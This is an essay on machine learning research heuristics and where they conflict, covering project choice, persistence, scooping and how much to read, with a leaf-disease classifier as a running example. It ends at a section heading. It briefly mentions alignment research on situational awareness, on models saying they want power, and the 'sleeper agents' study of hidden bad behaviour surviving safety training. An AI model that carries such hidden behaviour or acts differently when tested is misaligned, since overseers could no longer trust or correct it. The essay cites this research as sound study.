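# Research heuristics from senior machine learning researchers: how to use them, where they conflict and where they mislead

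## The advice and the work it is meant to guide

Machine learning researchers build programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Their work is mostly experimental. They train a model to test an idea, measure how well it does and decide what to try next. They can seldom tell from theory which idea will work, so they rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose. Several well-known researchers have written down their heuristics, and newcomers still learn from these texts, though the researchers' own success is weak evidence that the heuristics work.

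### A small project and the choices in it

An invented project shows where such rules apply. A student wants to know whether a neural network can recognise rust, a fungal disease, in photographs of wheat leaves. (A neural network is a model made of many simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength.) She has 5,000 photographs from three farms, and an agronomist has labelled 500 of them diseased and 4,500 healthy. She sets aside 1,000 photographs at random as a test set and trains a standard image network on the rest. During training, the program feeds the network a few photographs at a time, computes a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse, and adjusts the connection strengths to reduce it.

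After a few hours she runs the network on the test set and computes a metric, a number that measures how well the model does. Her metric is accuracy, the share of photographs the network gets right, and the result is 93%. As an experiment, she trains the network again with mirrored copies of the training photographs added, and accuracy rises to 94%.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because nine leaves in ten are healthy. A program that always answers "healthy", without using the photograph, scores about 90%. Such a program is a baseline, a simple or existing method whose score a new method must beat. The gain from the mirrored copies is ten photographs in a thousand, which could be due to chance in which photographs were drawn for the test set.

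She had no formula for most of these decisions. Her random split probably put leaves from the same plant into both the training data and the test set, so the network may score well by recognising individual plants. Holding back one whole farm for testing would avoid that, but it would leave less variety to train on and be a harder test. Accuracy treats a missed infection and a false alarm as equally bad, though a farmer would not. Adding mirrored copies was one of dozens of things she could have tried. Now she has to decide whether to write up the 94%, look for a mistake in her code, study the sixty photographs the network got wrong, or drop the project for a better one. She can use statistics to put an error margin on the score, but not to decide whether the question deserves another month.

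### The main texts

The oldest of the texts, Hamming and Kaiser's *You and your research* (1986), is not about machine learning. It records a talk Richard Hamming gave on March 7, 1986 about why so few scientists make significant contributions. Hamming had retired from Bell Labs and was then a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School in California. He spoke to about 200 working scientists, both staff and visitors, at Bell Communications Research, an industrial laboratory.

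John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, wrote *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research* (2020) in December 2017 for the company's fellows and posted it publicly two years later. He wrote it after five years of graduate school and two years at OpenAI. The guide advises "up-and-coming researchers" on choosing problems, making steady progress on them and continuing to learn.

Jacob Steinhardt's *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018) has a narrower subject, the order in which to tackle the parts of a project when any of them might fail. Steinhardt, then at Stanford, took his examples from machine learning and mathematics but meant his advice for uncertain projects in general. He reports that he made little progress for over a year before adopting the approach and then finished a project every four months on average, though he says other changes also contributed.

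Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, was running AI at Tesla when he published *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), which grew out of a tweet listing common mistakes. It is written for readers who want to apply a neural network to a new problem, so it serves engineers as much as researchers. Karpathy has since returned to research. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he joined Anthropic in May 2026 to help start a team that uses its Claude models to speed up work on pretraining, the large training runs that give a model its core knowledge and abilities.

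The two most recent texts come from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) for his own collaborators, many of them on a first project. In judging them, he gives a weight of roughly 70% to getting ideas to work quickly, 20% to steering the project, and the rest to clear communication and things like being a good teammate. He says these criteria don't cover interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. Neel Nanda, who specializes in interpretability, wrote *How I think about my research process* (2025) and its sequels for people in that area, but hoped they would also be useful in any empirical science where results come quickly. He had supervised more than 20 papers by then. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda leads an AI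 safety team at Google DeepMind and has mentored 50 junior researchers.

These authors read one another. Schulman recommends Hamming first, and also Michael Nielsen's *Principles of Effective Research*. Perez and Nanda both recommend Steinhardt's essay. The AI researcher Jason Wei ends *Practicing AI research* by naming Hamming, Schulman, Nielsen and Karpathy as sources of better advice. When the texts agree, it is partly because later authors learned from earlier ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence for a rule than six independent discoveries of it would be.

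Teachers still recommend these texts. The student group MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) ends its AI safety course with a week on research practice, and the recommended readings in its *Week 8* include Schulman and Steinhardt, along with other pieces by Perez and Nanda. Similar ideas also spread without the texts. Brando Miranda (2026), writing at Stanford, describes "vectoring", an idea from Michael Bernstein's research course there, which means working on the assumption you are least sure of. Miranda pairs it with "velocity", the rate at which uncertainty falls. By this measure, a week of five failed ideas is a good one if the researcher learned something from each failure, while a week spent writing a thousand lines of clean code with no experimental result is a bad one.

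### Why machine learning invites rules of thumb

Many fields have uncertain outcomes, but machine learning is unusual in that training also "fails silently", which is Karpathy's main reason for writing. In ordinary programming, many mistakes stop the program with an error message. A network with a mistake in its code will usually train anyway but, in Karpathy's words, "silently work a bit worse". A mistake like this, which raises no warning and leaves plausible but wrong results, is a silent bug.

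Karpathy gives examples of bugs that don't crash the program and still produce a score that could be published. In one, a programmer mirrors some of the training images but forgets to swap the labels that depend on left and right. The network can still do well, because it learns to recognise mirrored images (from backwards lettering, say) and reverses its answers for them. In another, an off-by-one error gives a text-predicting model the word it is supposed to predict, which makes its score misleadingly high. In a third, a programmer means to cap the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the network, but caps the loss by accident, so the network doesn't learn from the most unusual examples.

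The available counts of silent bugs come from small samples. *torchtest2* (2026), a paper on a testing tool for the neural network library PyTorch, sorts 28 problem reports that earlier researchers had reproduced. Thirteen describe errors that stop the program, six are users' questions, and nine describe silent bugs. A tool that examines only the model could not catch six of those nine. In one of the six, the code shuffled the inputs and their labels independently, so they no longer matched. The real share of silent bugs is presumably higher, since a bug is reported only after somebody notices it. Professional software has silent bugs too. *TTrace* (2025) describes a checking tool for Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, Nvidia's software for training large models on many processors. The tool caught all 11 silent bugs that the researchers had reproduced from the projects' public records, and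 it found three new ones, which Nvidia confirmed, in the latest stable releases.

Even with correct code, a failed experiment is hard to interpret. Schulman points out that a good idea with one wrong detail may show no sign of working, which makes it look the same as an idea that will never work. In Steinhardt's rough example, a method has three interdependent parts and there are ten ways to build each, which gives 1,000 possible versions. A researcher who tries one version and sees it fail has tested 0.1% of them.

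Researchers can't try all thousand, because experiments take time and money. The leaf classifier needs a few hours on one machine. At the other extreme, the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to scaling experiments, basic research, generating artificial training data and other development work.

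In his second post, *My research process*, Nanda defines a feedback loop as the path from having an idea for an experiment to seeing its result. Researchers usually start a project confused and need many of these loops. They can't run them all in parallel because each result affects what they should ask next. If each loop takes a day, twenty questions that each depend on the previous answer take twenty days, however many computers are available.

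### The recurring rules

Most of the advice comes down to a short list:

- Work on a problem whose solution would matter.
- Find out what others have already done before claiming to add to it.
- Write early, because a draft exposes gaps while there is still time to run the missing experiments.
- Do first whatever yields the most information per hour about whether the project can succeed.
- Get a simple method working before a complicated one, and compare the two.
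- Look at the raw data and at the model's actual outputs as well as at the summary scores.
- Keep experiments small and quick, so that the feedback loop stays short.
- Treat a surprising result as a probable mistake until a check rules that out.
- When something odd turns up, decide deliberately whether to pursue it.

The authors disagree once the rules get more specific than this. Schulman tells beginners to read a lot of papers, and textbooks too, while Perez calls reading papers "generally not very important" next to running experiments, with exceptions such as the start of a project. Perez gives the speed of implementation alone a weight of 45%, but Karpathy warns that a "fast and furious" approach to training networks "only leads to suffering". Some of this disagreement arises because they write for different readers. Perez's collaborators can often test an idea by sending a few messages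 to an existing language model. Karpathy's readers are training a network on their own data, where a silent bug from the first afternoon can spoil a month of results.

### Research taste and the stages of a project

Knowing which rule to apply takes judgment, which researchers call taste. Many use the word fairly narrowly. Schulman and Wei apply it to choosing problems or topics, and *Research Taste*, an AI Alignment Forum entry by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, defines it as the intuition that leads researchers to productive lines of inquiry. Nanda uses it more broadly, for the judgment behind open-ended research decisions, and his sense is more useful for following a project from beginning to end. It includes choosing problems, noticing which anomaly deserves a closer look, designing an experiment that can tell two explanations apart, and identifying the claim that the evidence will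 support. The leaf student needed taste to choose her question, and she needs it again if most of her sixty errors turn out to come from one farm. Nanda thinks people learn taste mainly by making predictions and seeing which ones fail, and that a good mentor can speed this up considerably.

Nanda divides a project into four stages: problem choice, exploration, understanding and distillation. A beginner with a mentor can often get through the first stage quickly.

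During exploration the researcher doesn't yet know what to ask. Nanda's example starts with the vague question of what changes inside a language model when developers train it further to hold conversations. At first the researcher runs many quick experiments and plots the data in different ways, simply to gain information. The stage ends when the researcher can write down a hypothesis and say what evidence would count against it. In the example, the hypothesis is that chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the special marker that closes the user's turn. Much of the work is discovering that where a model stores information is an interesting question, and it is often easy to turn that question into a precise hypothesis.

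In the understanding stage, the researcher tests the hypothesis by looking for other explanations, building strong baselines and checking for bugs, and often has to go back to exploring when a result makes no sense. In the distillation stage, the researcher reduces the findings to a few claims and assembles evidence that would persuade a sceptical outsider, which is harder than persuading oneself. Writing tends to reveal missing experiments, so Nanda typically tells the people he mentors to start this stage a month before a conference deadline.

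Whether a habit is good depends on the stage of research. A researcher who is exploring can reasonably spend an afternoon on a single prompt that a model handled strangely. Once the researcher is testing a hypothesis, Nanda wants numbers. If only individual examples will do, he wants them chosen at random, because researchers can easily pick flattering ones without noticing. The leaf student went straight to testing and had a score of 94% before she had looked properly at her photographs. Nanda more often sees the opposite mistake, in which junior researchers who are still exploring think they should already have a clear hypothesis and an obvious next step, and get stuck because they have neither. He suggests they learn standard ways to investigate a problem and get comfortable with not yet knowing what they will find.

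## Choosing a project: start from a goal or from an idea

The leaf student trained a standard network, added mirrored photographs and gained one point of accuracy. Schulman would call this idea-driven research, in which someone reads how others did X, thinks of a way to do it better and tests it. In goal-driven research, she would first choose a specific outcome and then work on whatever stood in its way. Her goal might be a phone app that finds rust on farms that weren't in the training data. She would then care about mirrored photographs only if they helped the app do this, and would have to ask how different the leaves on a fourth farm might look.

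The two kinds overlap, since most ideas serve a goal that a whole subfield shares. Schulman therefore uses "goal-driven" only for projects with a narrower goal, usually to "make X work for the first time".

### Schulman's case for goals

Schulman recommends that most people start from a goal, mainly because researchers all over the world read the same papers and think of the same next steps, so ideas are easy to duplicate. To make breakthroughs by starting from an idea, a person needs an exceptionally deep understanding of the subject and a view of it that few others hold. A specific goal makes it easier to develop an unusual view, because it raises questions that other people have no reason to ask. It also helps morale on a long project and lets a team divide up the work, whereas a project built on an idea suits one or two people.

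Schulman's example comes from the second half of his PhD, when he worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. He wanted a simulated humanoid to learn to run from scratch. After some exploration, he settled on policy gradient methods, which adjust the network controlling the robot to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Around the time of his first results, DeepMind showed a program playing Atari games using Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Many researchers rushed to improve Q-learning on Atari. Schulman had already tried it and judged it wrong for locomotion, so he kept working on policy gradients. He developed TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which limits how much one update can change the robot's behaviour, and GAE (generalized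 advantage estimation), which gives steadier estimates of how good each action was. The humanoid eventually ran. PPO (proximal policy optimization) followed later, and these algorithms became his best-known work.

The story shows how a goal can keep a researcher from working on the same problems as everyone else. But it is a single case, told by someone who succeeded. A researcher who ignored the Atari result to pursue a goal and then failed would probably not have written a guide.

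People pursuing a goal tend to take it too literally. Suppose most of the student's diseased leaves came from one farm. She could raise her score by giving the network each photograph's location, but nobody would learn anything about rust. Schulman tells researchers to accept only solutions that look general enough to use on other problems. He did adjust the humanoid's inputs and rewards to get the first signs of learning, but he kept those changes simple and didn't let them shape the learning algorithm. This restraint proved useful later, when researchers used PPO to train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers.

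He also wants people to ask at the outset how large an improvement a project could bring if it went well, for example 10% or tenfold. Small improvements are most useful when they add up to something larger. The 2012 network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton that transformed image recognition combined many small gains and had no radically new component. A method that offers only a small gain has to be very simple, or nobody will use it. Some goals are also bad. Wei started out aiming for as many conference acceptances as possible, and thinks this led to some of his incremental work in 2021.

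### Starting from something that seems to work

In *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez says he sometimes picks a problem and looks for an approach ("top-down"), and sometimes notices that something works and follows it up ("bottom-up"). He can't say which he does more, but he thinks alignment researchers underrate bottom-up work. It differs a little from what Schulman calls idea-driven research, because it starts more often from one of Perez's own results than from a gap in a paper.

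One such project concerned situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. Perez woke up wondering how a model would answer a question, typed it in and found the answers interesting. He knew other people cared about the topic, and he didn't spend half a day reading about it before trying the question. In projects like this, he writes up about a day's experiments with a note on why they might matter, sends the document to colleagues and uses their reaction to help decide whether to continue.

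If the direction turns out to be unimportant, he has lost a day at most. A concrete result also makes it easier to discuss whether a topic matters, which depends heavily on the details. The method works best just after a new generation of models appears, when few people have tried even the obvious things.

Perez himself says that working purely bottom-up suits junior researchers less well unless a mentor supplies the general direction. He also says that a quick experiment can't settle every doubt. Before the "sleeper agents" project, which found that safety training can fail to remove hidden bad behaviour from a model, his colleague Evan Hubinger spent a week just thinking about what kind of misbehaving model would be worth building.

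A reader commented under the interview that this approach leads to mediocre projects. The reader argued that someone who picks whatever is quick and already being discussed will publish reliably but mostly do work that another person would have done anyway. Perez replied that people who don't like his research shouldn't take his advice on choosing projects. He thought the rest of the disagreement was about whether good research agendas are short of people. He believes some are, and that a fast worker could double the amount of good work on one. He agrees that his approach is wrong for anyone who thinks the existing agendas are poor or already well staffed.

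### The maze experiment

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, computer scientists then at the University of Central Florida, raise a more radical objection to goals, arguing that pursuing an ambitious objective can steer a search away from the steps that lead to it. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they tested this with simulated robots in a maze.

A small neural network steered each robot, using sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the exit. An evolutionary program kept a population of 250 networks, gave each a fixed time in the maze and bred new ones from the high scorers with random changes. The researchers ran this program with two different scores. The first measured progress towards the objective:

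f = b − d

Here d is the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the exit, and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. The second score, for what they call novelty search, left the exit out altogether:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Each robot's score was the average squared distance between its final position and the 15 nearest final positions of other robots, drawn from the current population and an archive of earlier robots that had ended up somewhere unusual. A robot therefore scored well by stopping where few had stopped before, even in a corner far from the exit. The program checked separately whether any robot had got out.

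Both mazes had dead ends close to the exit. In the hard one, robots also had to go through areas far from the exit before reaching it. As a control, the researchers assigned scores at random. They also tried a version of the hard maze with two outer walls removed, so robots could wander into empty space.

| Maze | Runs per method | Solved by novelty search | Solved by objective-based search | Solved with random scores |
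|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | not tried |

In the hard maze, rewarding robots for getting near the exit worked no better than rewarding them at random. Even in the medium maze, objective-based search needed three times as many trials on average as novelty search. Novelty search also did better at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Its walkers covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 for objective-based search. Nearly all early walkers fall over, so scoring them by distance gives no credit for a clumsy leg swing that might later become a stride.

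A researcher with a goal, however, is in a better position than the program was. The program scored candidates only by a straight-line distance and bred from those that did well. Schulman wanted a humanoid to run, and because he could reason about what stood in the way, he spent his time on the mathematics of policy gradients, which looks nothing like running. Lehman and Stanley would answer that such reasoning gets harder as goals get more ambitious, because nobody can then say in advance which intermediate steps deserve a reward. Schulman's own history partly supports them. In the first half of his PhD he worked on getting a robot to tie knots in rope, and the most influential result was a method for planning the robot's movements, a subproblem he hadn't expected.

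Novelty search also makes far more attempts than a researcher can. It needed about 35,000 trials to solve the hard maze, while a researcher might finish a few dozen projects in a career. A whole field has enough people to explore many directions, so the argument fits a field better than it fits any one researcher.

The maze without outer walls shows the risk of following curiosity alone. Robots could earn novelty scores indefinitely by stopping at new spots outside, without learning anything about mazes. Research carries the same risk, because almost any experiment that nobody has run is novel. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better". In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they extend the case for novelty search to human affairs, pointing out that jazz and blues led to rock and roll although no one had set out to invent it. Examples like this are easy to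 find afterwards, and they leave out the experiments in music that led nowhere.

A bad measure of progress can also mislead researchers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which re-express a language model's internal activity as a small number of features that people can sometimes understand. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) recount that the field found designs with better technical scores, such as a smaller error in reproducing the original activity, but the team couldn't say what a smaller error was good for. They learned far more from practical tests. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't.

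They responded by choosing better tests and keeping the goal. Every project now needs a "proxy task", a concrete task on which success would convince the team that it was getting closer to its real aim. Such a task is harder to find when the goal has no metric. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* still allows projects driven by curiosity, provided that researchers start in a setting likely to be useful, limit the time and finish with a proxy task. One commenter thought this approach steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would lead to. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes in smaller steps. Both could be right, but a student choosing next year's project is probably working on one of those smaller steps and would lose little by setting a time limit.

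### The cost of being scooped

Schulman's main argument for goals is that idea-driven researchers run a high risk of getting scooped (somebody else publishes the same result first). But Perez tells his collaborators in *Tips for empirical alignment research* that they are "almost never actually scooped". He says beginners see other people's work as closer to their own than it is. For example, one group may study whether models do better when they write out their reasoning, while another studies whether the written reasoning is faithful to how the model reached its answer. When two groups seem to have the same project, Perez suggests a half-hour conversation, in which they almost always find a different angle.

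Both claims can be true, because one is about machine learning as a whole and the other is about a much smaller field. Perez's claim may be getting less true, since Wiblin describes interpretability as growing from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. But some areas are still small. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on the pragmatic kind of interpretability that the DeepMind team now favours. In a group that size, a researcher can find out what most people are doing by asking them.

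Neither Schulman nor Perez gives any numbers, so the ones here come from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used a database to which scientists must upload each structure before they publish it. The database typically keeps the structure hidden for two to six months, until about the time the paper appears. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams had independently uploaded the same structure before a rival's became public. These races involved 5% of all projects.

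Being scooped did limited damage. Scooped projects were only 2.6% less likely to be published, though nearly 20% less likely to reach a top-ten journal. They received 21% fewer citations than the winning projects, so the winner got 56% of the pair's citations and the loser 44%. The scooped scientists' later work received 20% fewer citations overall, and 34% fewer for novices. Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, and the average respondent expected a citation loss of 59%. Respondents put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, but the actual rate was about 3% (or 8% for projects like the one in the survey question).

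The 3% figure covers only the last few months of a project and only near-identical results, so the risk over a whole project must be higher. Some teams learned they had been scooped while still analysing their data. Those that carried on took 1.4 years longer than teams scooped later, and they tended to add more structures and write more about what the protein does. Some used the winner's structure to help work out their own. This fits Perez's view that being scooped can be a gift, since someone else has done part of the work, but these teams still received 28% fewer citations than the winners.

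It's unclear how much of this applies to machine learning. A protein has one correct structure, so the second paper adds little, whereas two machine learning papers with the same idea usually differ in their data or models. Losing the race should therefore do less harm in machine learning. Structural biologists are also unusually secretive, and 80% of those surveyed rarely or never share a paper before a journal publishes it. Machine learning researchers commonly post theirs online first, which gives a rival more time to adjust. Hill and Stein suggest only that their broad conclusions may apply to similar life sciences.

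Their data raise a problem for Schulman's argument, because each team of biologists had a specific goal, the shape of one particular protein, and they still ended up competing. A goal keeps a researcher from competing with others only if they don't share it. In a companion study, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein argue that the most promising projects attract the most competitors and so become the most rushed. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that scientists in the most competitive races uploaded their findings two months sooner than those working on lower-priority proteins, and that the quality was significantly lower. A student who picks an obviously important goal should expect competitors, so she needs an unusual approach to it or a part of it that others have neglected.

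### When to persist and when to switch

Schulman and Perez also disagree about when to leave a project. Schulman thinks researchers more often give up on promising ideas too early than hold on too long. While work on the current idea drags on, a new one looks better partly because nobody has run into its difficulties yet, but its first results are usually disappointing too. He suggests looking back over several months of work. There should be many small dead ends, but most of the time should have gone into projects that ended in a paper or a blog post. Someone with many half-finished projects, none of which clearly failed, should switch less.

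Perez worries about projects that make some progress but never produce a clear result. They always seem worth another week, because it would achieve something. He finds it helps to ask whether he would achieve more by spending that week on the best alternative. He once spent about a fifth of his time having a company write test questions that would show, for instance, whether language models say they want power. Each round took about a week. He was convinced that a language model could write the questions itself, so he tried it one weekend and had working tests by the end of it. He then dropped his main project to work on this one.

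Schulman and Perez disagree less than they seem to. Schulman is happy for people to jump to a new idea if it is quick to try and could bring a large benefit, and Perez moved to something he had already seen working. Their remaining disagreement depends mostly on how good the alternatives are. In the comments on *Tips for empirical alignment research*, a reader cites Michael Bernstein's idea of a "swamp", where a project needs some technique to work and every attempt at it has failed. Bernstein recommends testing as many ideas as possible in a short time. Perez replies that people working on language models should rarely be in a swamp, since there are easier problems nearby. Switching projects is much less attractive in a field where the first result takes months.

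Beginners also lose more time when they switch projects. Perez roughly estimates that a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project achieves almost nothing, because meetings, reading and keeping track of the code use up the time, while 30 hours gives about ten useful ones. A 40-hour week would therefore give about 20 useful hours on one project, but almost none if split evenly between two. He advises beginners to explore alternatives by talking to people and writing two-page plans. Switching to an unfamiliar field takes even more time because there is a new literature to learn.

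The leaf student has good reason to persist if most of her sixty errors come from one farm, because she then has a specific problem to solve and can name things she hasn't tried. Failures that rule something out are also a reason to continue. If all she has left is a list of small changes to the photographs, each worth perhaps half a point, she should look for another project. She should also consider switching if a short trial of another project has already gone better, or if another group has solved her problem.

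### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down one outcome that would be worth a year's work, and make it narrower than the goal of the whole subfield. If nothing comes to mind, follow something odd or promising for a fixed time, then try again.
2. Spend a day on a rough version of each of two or three approaches. If even the first experiment would take a month to set up, look for a simpler one that gives a similar signal.
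3. Put the problem, the approach and the planned experiments on two pages. Ask people with good judgment whether it would matter if everything worked.
4. Talk to any group that seems to be doing the same thing. If the overlap is real and they are ahead, join them or change the angle.
5. Commit to one project and set a date to review it. Until then, write new ideas down, and test one only if it is quick and could pay off greatly. Schulman suggests one day a week for work unrelated to the main project, though he hadn't tried this himself.
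6. At the review, compare the project with the best alternative that has had a short trial of its own. Switch if the alternative is clearly ahead, and save any by-product that other people could use.

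## Deciding how much to read before starting

The leaf student now wants to build a phone app that finds rust on unfamiliar farms. She could spend a month reading about plant disease and image recognition, or start training networks tomorrow. Well-known researchers give opposite advice, partly because they have different reasons for reading in mind.

### What the texts recommend

Schulman suggests that people early in their careers read a lot and split their reading time about evenly between textbooks and papers. Most students stop reading textbooks once they finish their courses, which he thinks is a mistake. A conference paper typically has one main new idea, and readers may spend longer on its notation than on the idea, while a good textbook organizes decades of ideas in a single notation. He also recommends PhD theses, mainly for their introductions and conclusions, where someone who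 knows the field well gives an overview of it.

He also tells beginners to reimplement published methods. Because they know what score to expect, they can quickly tell from a low one that they have made a mistake. In original research, they have no expected score to compare against. In *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, recorded for a DeepLearning.AI course, the interviewer Andrew Ng also recommends replicating papers, and adds that the work takes so long that it limits how many a person reads. Hinton agrees that replication reveals the small tricks needed to make a method work.

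Perez, who rates reading well below running experiments, names three exceptions in *Tips for empirical alignment research*:

- A researcher is starting a new project and needs to know what others have done, and to pick up useful tricks.
- A highly relevant paper comes out in the middle of a project.
- The area already has a lot of relevant work. His examples are adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them) and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave).

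He usually reads only the title, abstract and first figure of a loosely related paper. He reads a directly related one from start to finish, sometimes including the appendix. He hears about most papers from colleagues and social media, and thinks asking people what exists often works better than searching.

Perez and Schulman mostly answer different questions. Perez compares an hour of reading with an hour of experiments on the same project. Schulman is talking about time set aside from the current project to keep building general knowledge. The leaf student also falls under Perez's first exception, so both would have her read something now. They would still disagree about how much, since a few textbooks could take her a year.

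### Does reading narrow a researcher's thinking?

Asked about library work after his 1986 talk, Hamming described a very clever colleague at Bell Labs who read everything and could supply references on any subject. Hamming had predicted that no scientific effect would ever be named after the man. He warned that people who constantly read what others have done "will think the way they thought". He advised getting the problem clear and then refusing to look at any answers until one has thought it through. He still considered reading necessary, but more to learn what the problems are than to find solutions.

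Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, goes further in the *Geoffrey Hinton interview*. He tells creative researchers to read a little, notice something that everybody seems to be doing wrong, work out how to do it right and ignore people who say it's no good. He argues that if their intuitions are good, they will eventually succeed by following them, and if their intuitions are bad, it doesn't matter what they do. Here he treats intuition as fixed, whereas Schulman recommends reading partly to improve it. But Hinton also ends by telling people to read enough to start developing intuitions.

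Hinton's career shows what a researcher can miss by reading little. In 1982 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams developed backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each connection in a network should change. They later learned that several others had also invented it, and that Paul Werbos had published it years before. The duplication did little harm, because few people had noticed Werbos's version and the trio persuaded the field with their 1986 paper in *Nature*. In the same interview, Hinton says he is pushing another idea that nobody else believes in, an image-recognition design called capsules. Capsules have not become standard. Students hear his advice because he was right about an earlier unpopular idea, neural networks themselves.

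He has since put the point more mildly. According to the University of Toronto's *‘Follow your curiosity’*, he told prospective students that he solves problems first and reads afterwards, and finds papers hard to read because he is easily distracted. But he thought either order could be right, depending on the person.

Experiments on design tasks give Hamming's warning some support. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, pooled 43 studies of what happens when people see examples before producing ideas. Those who saw examples came up with fewer categories of ideas and stayed closer to the examples, but their ideas were more novel. In *Design fixation from initial examples*, half the students saw an example solution and half produced their own initial design, and then all of them brainstormed for 30 minutes. The students who started with their own design stuck to it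 more closely than the others stuck to the example. Someone who follows Hamming's advice should therefore sketch two or three approaches before reading, to avoid getting attached to the first.

### What thinking can replace

Thinking from first principles means reasoning from the basic facts of a problem instead of from what others have tried. How far this can replace reading depends on what the researcher needs to know.

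The leaf student can't learn from it whether somebody has already built her app, or what score the best existing method reaches. Those facts are about other people's work, so she has to look them up or ask. If a published network already gets 97% on farms it has never seen, her 94% on familiar farms is not an improvement.

A researcher could work out some methods for herself, but a textbook might explain in an hour what would take her weeks to derive. Even then, she would miss practical tricks that others found by trial and error.

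Thinking works best for forming hypotheses. She can look at her sixty errors, notice that many show leaves in low evening light, and suspect that the network confuses yellow light with disease. She knows more about her photographs than she could learn from any paper. Schulman's worry about everyone reading the same papers also applies most strongly to this step.

Schulman builds his judgment about which ideas will matter by watching which published ideas others go on to use, and which they drop because the method is too complicated, too fragile or too small an improvement. Nobody can deduce from the mathematics which ideas others will use. Reading passively teaches little, though, so it helps to guess what a paper found before looking at its results.

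### Evidence from insiders and outsiders

If deep knowledge of a field mostly helps, researchers should do worse when they move away from what they know. Ryan Hill, Carolyn Stein and colleagues tested this in *The pivot penalty in research* (2025). For millions of papers, they compared the journals each paper cited with those its author had cited in recent work, and scored the difference from 0 (the same mix of journals) to 1 (no overlap). About 7.4% of the papers closest to the author's earlier work reached the top 5% for citations in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest away. They found a similar penalty in patents and among scientists who moved into COVID-19 research.

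The pivot penalty may not come from a lack of knowledge. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier version wanted more attention to other explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also questioned measuring a move by journals rather than fields. Scientists who change fields may also leave behind collaborators, equipment and a reputation, which they could not replace by reading.

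The best-known evidence in favor of outsiders comes from InnoCentive, a website where companies post research problems and offer cash prizes. Jeppesen and Lakhani's *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2009) studied 166 problems from 26 firms, most of which the firms' own scientists had already failed to solve. Outsiders solved 49 of them. Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed people who had submitted solutions and got 320 usable replies, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated how far the problem lay from their own expertise, from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). The odds of winning rose by 3.3% with each point.

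That effect is small and fairly fragile. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out the 36 respondents who had worked in teams, it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11). The winners weren't naive either. Around two thirds of all respondents had PhDs, and winners spent an average of 112 hours on their solutions, compared with 33 for everyone else. 72.5% of the winners said they had built at least partly on earlier solutions, their own or other people's. They often brought knowledge from one field to a problem in another, which is hard to do without knowing the first field well.

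How people search for solutions seems to matter as well as whether they come from outside the field. *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive-Search Processes, and Creativity* (Acar and van den Ende, 2016) analysed 230 solutions from a science contest platform. Outsiders tended to be more creative when they kept their search focused, and insiders when they worked hard and drew on widely varied knowledge. By this account, someone new to plant disease should pursue one promising line from her own background, while a plant pathologist should read outside the field.

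Neither the pivot study nor the InnoCentive study directly tests how much reading helps. Hill and colleagues measured how far scientists moved from their earlier work, but a scientist who moved a long way may have read for a year first. Jeppesen and Lakhani measured distance from the problem only among people who had chosen to submit something, so they couldn't see how outsiders would do on a randomly assigned problem. Their contests also suited outsiders unusually well, because a company had already written down the problem and the test for a solution, and its experts had tried the obvious methods. A newcomer is most likely to have a similar advantage on a problem that specialists can state clearly but have failed to solve, and much less likely to have it when she must first work out what the problem is.

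The First World War comes closer to a test, because it suddenly cut scientists off from foreign research. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) compared scientists who had relied on leading work from the enemy side with those who had relied on work from home. For example, biochemists in the United States had depended on foreign research more than American biologists had, and after 1914 their output in top journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists kept citing prewar enemy papers about as often as before, so they probably cited fewer of the newer ones more because they didn't know about them than for political reasons.

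Research on the two sides also became less similar, as one would expect if shared reading leads people to similar ideas. But scientists who had relied on enemy research introduced fewer new scientific terms and produced less work that earned Nobel nominations, so isolation didn't make them more original. They had lost conferences and personal contacts as well as journals, so the loss of reading explains only part of the decline. They also went without foreign work for years, which is much worse than putting off reading for a few days.

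### New areas, and AI that reads for you

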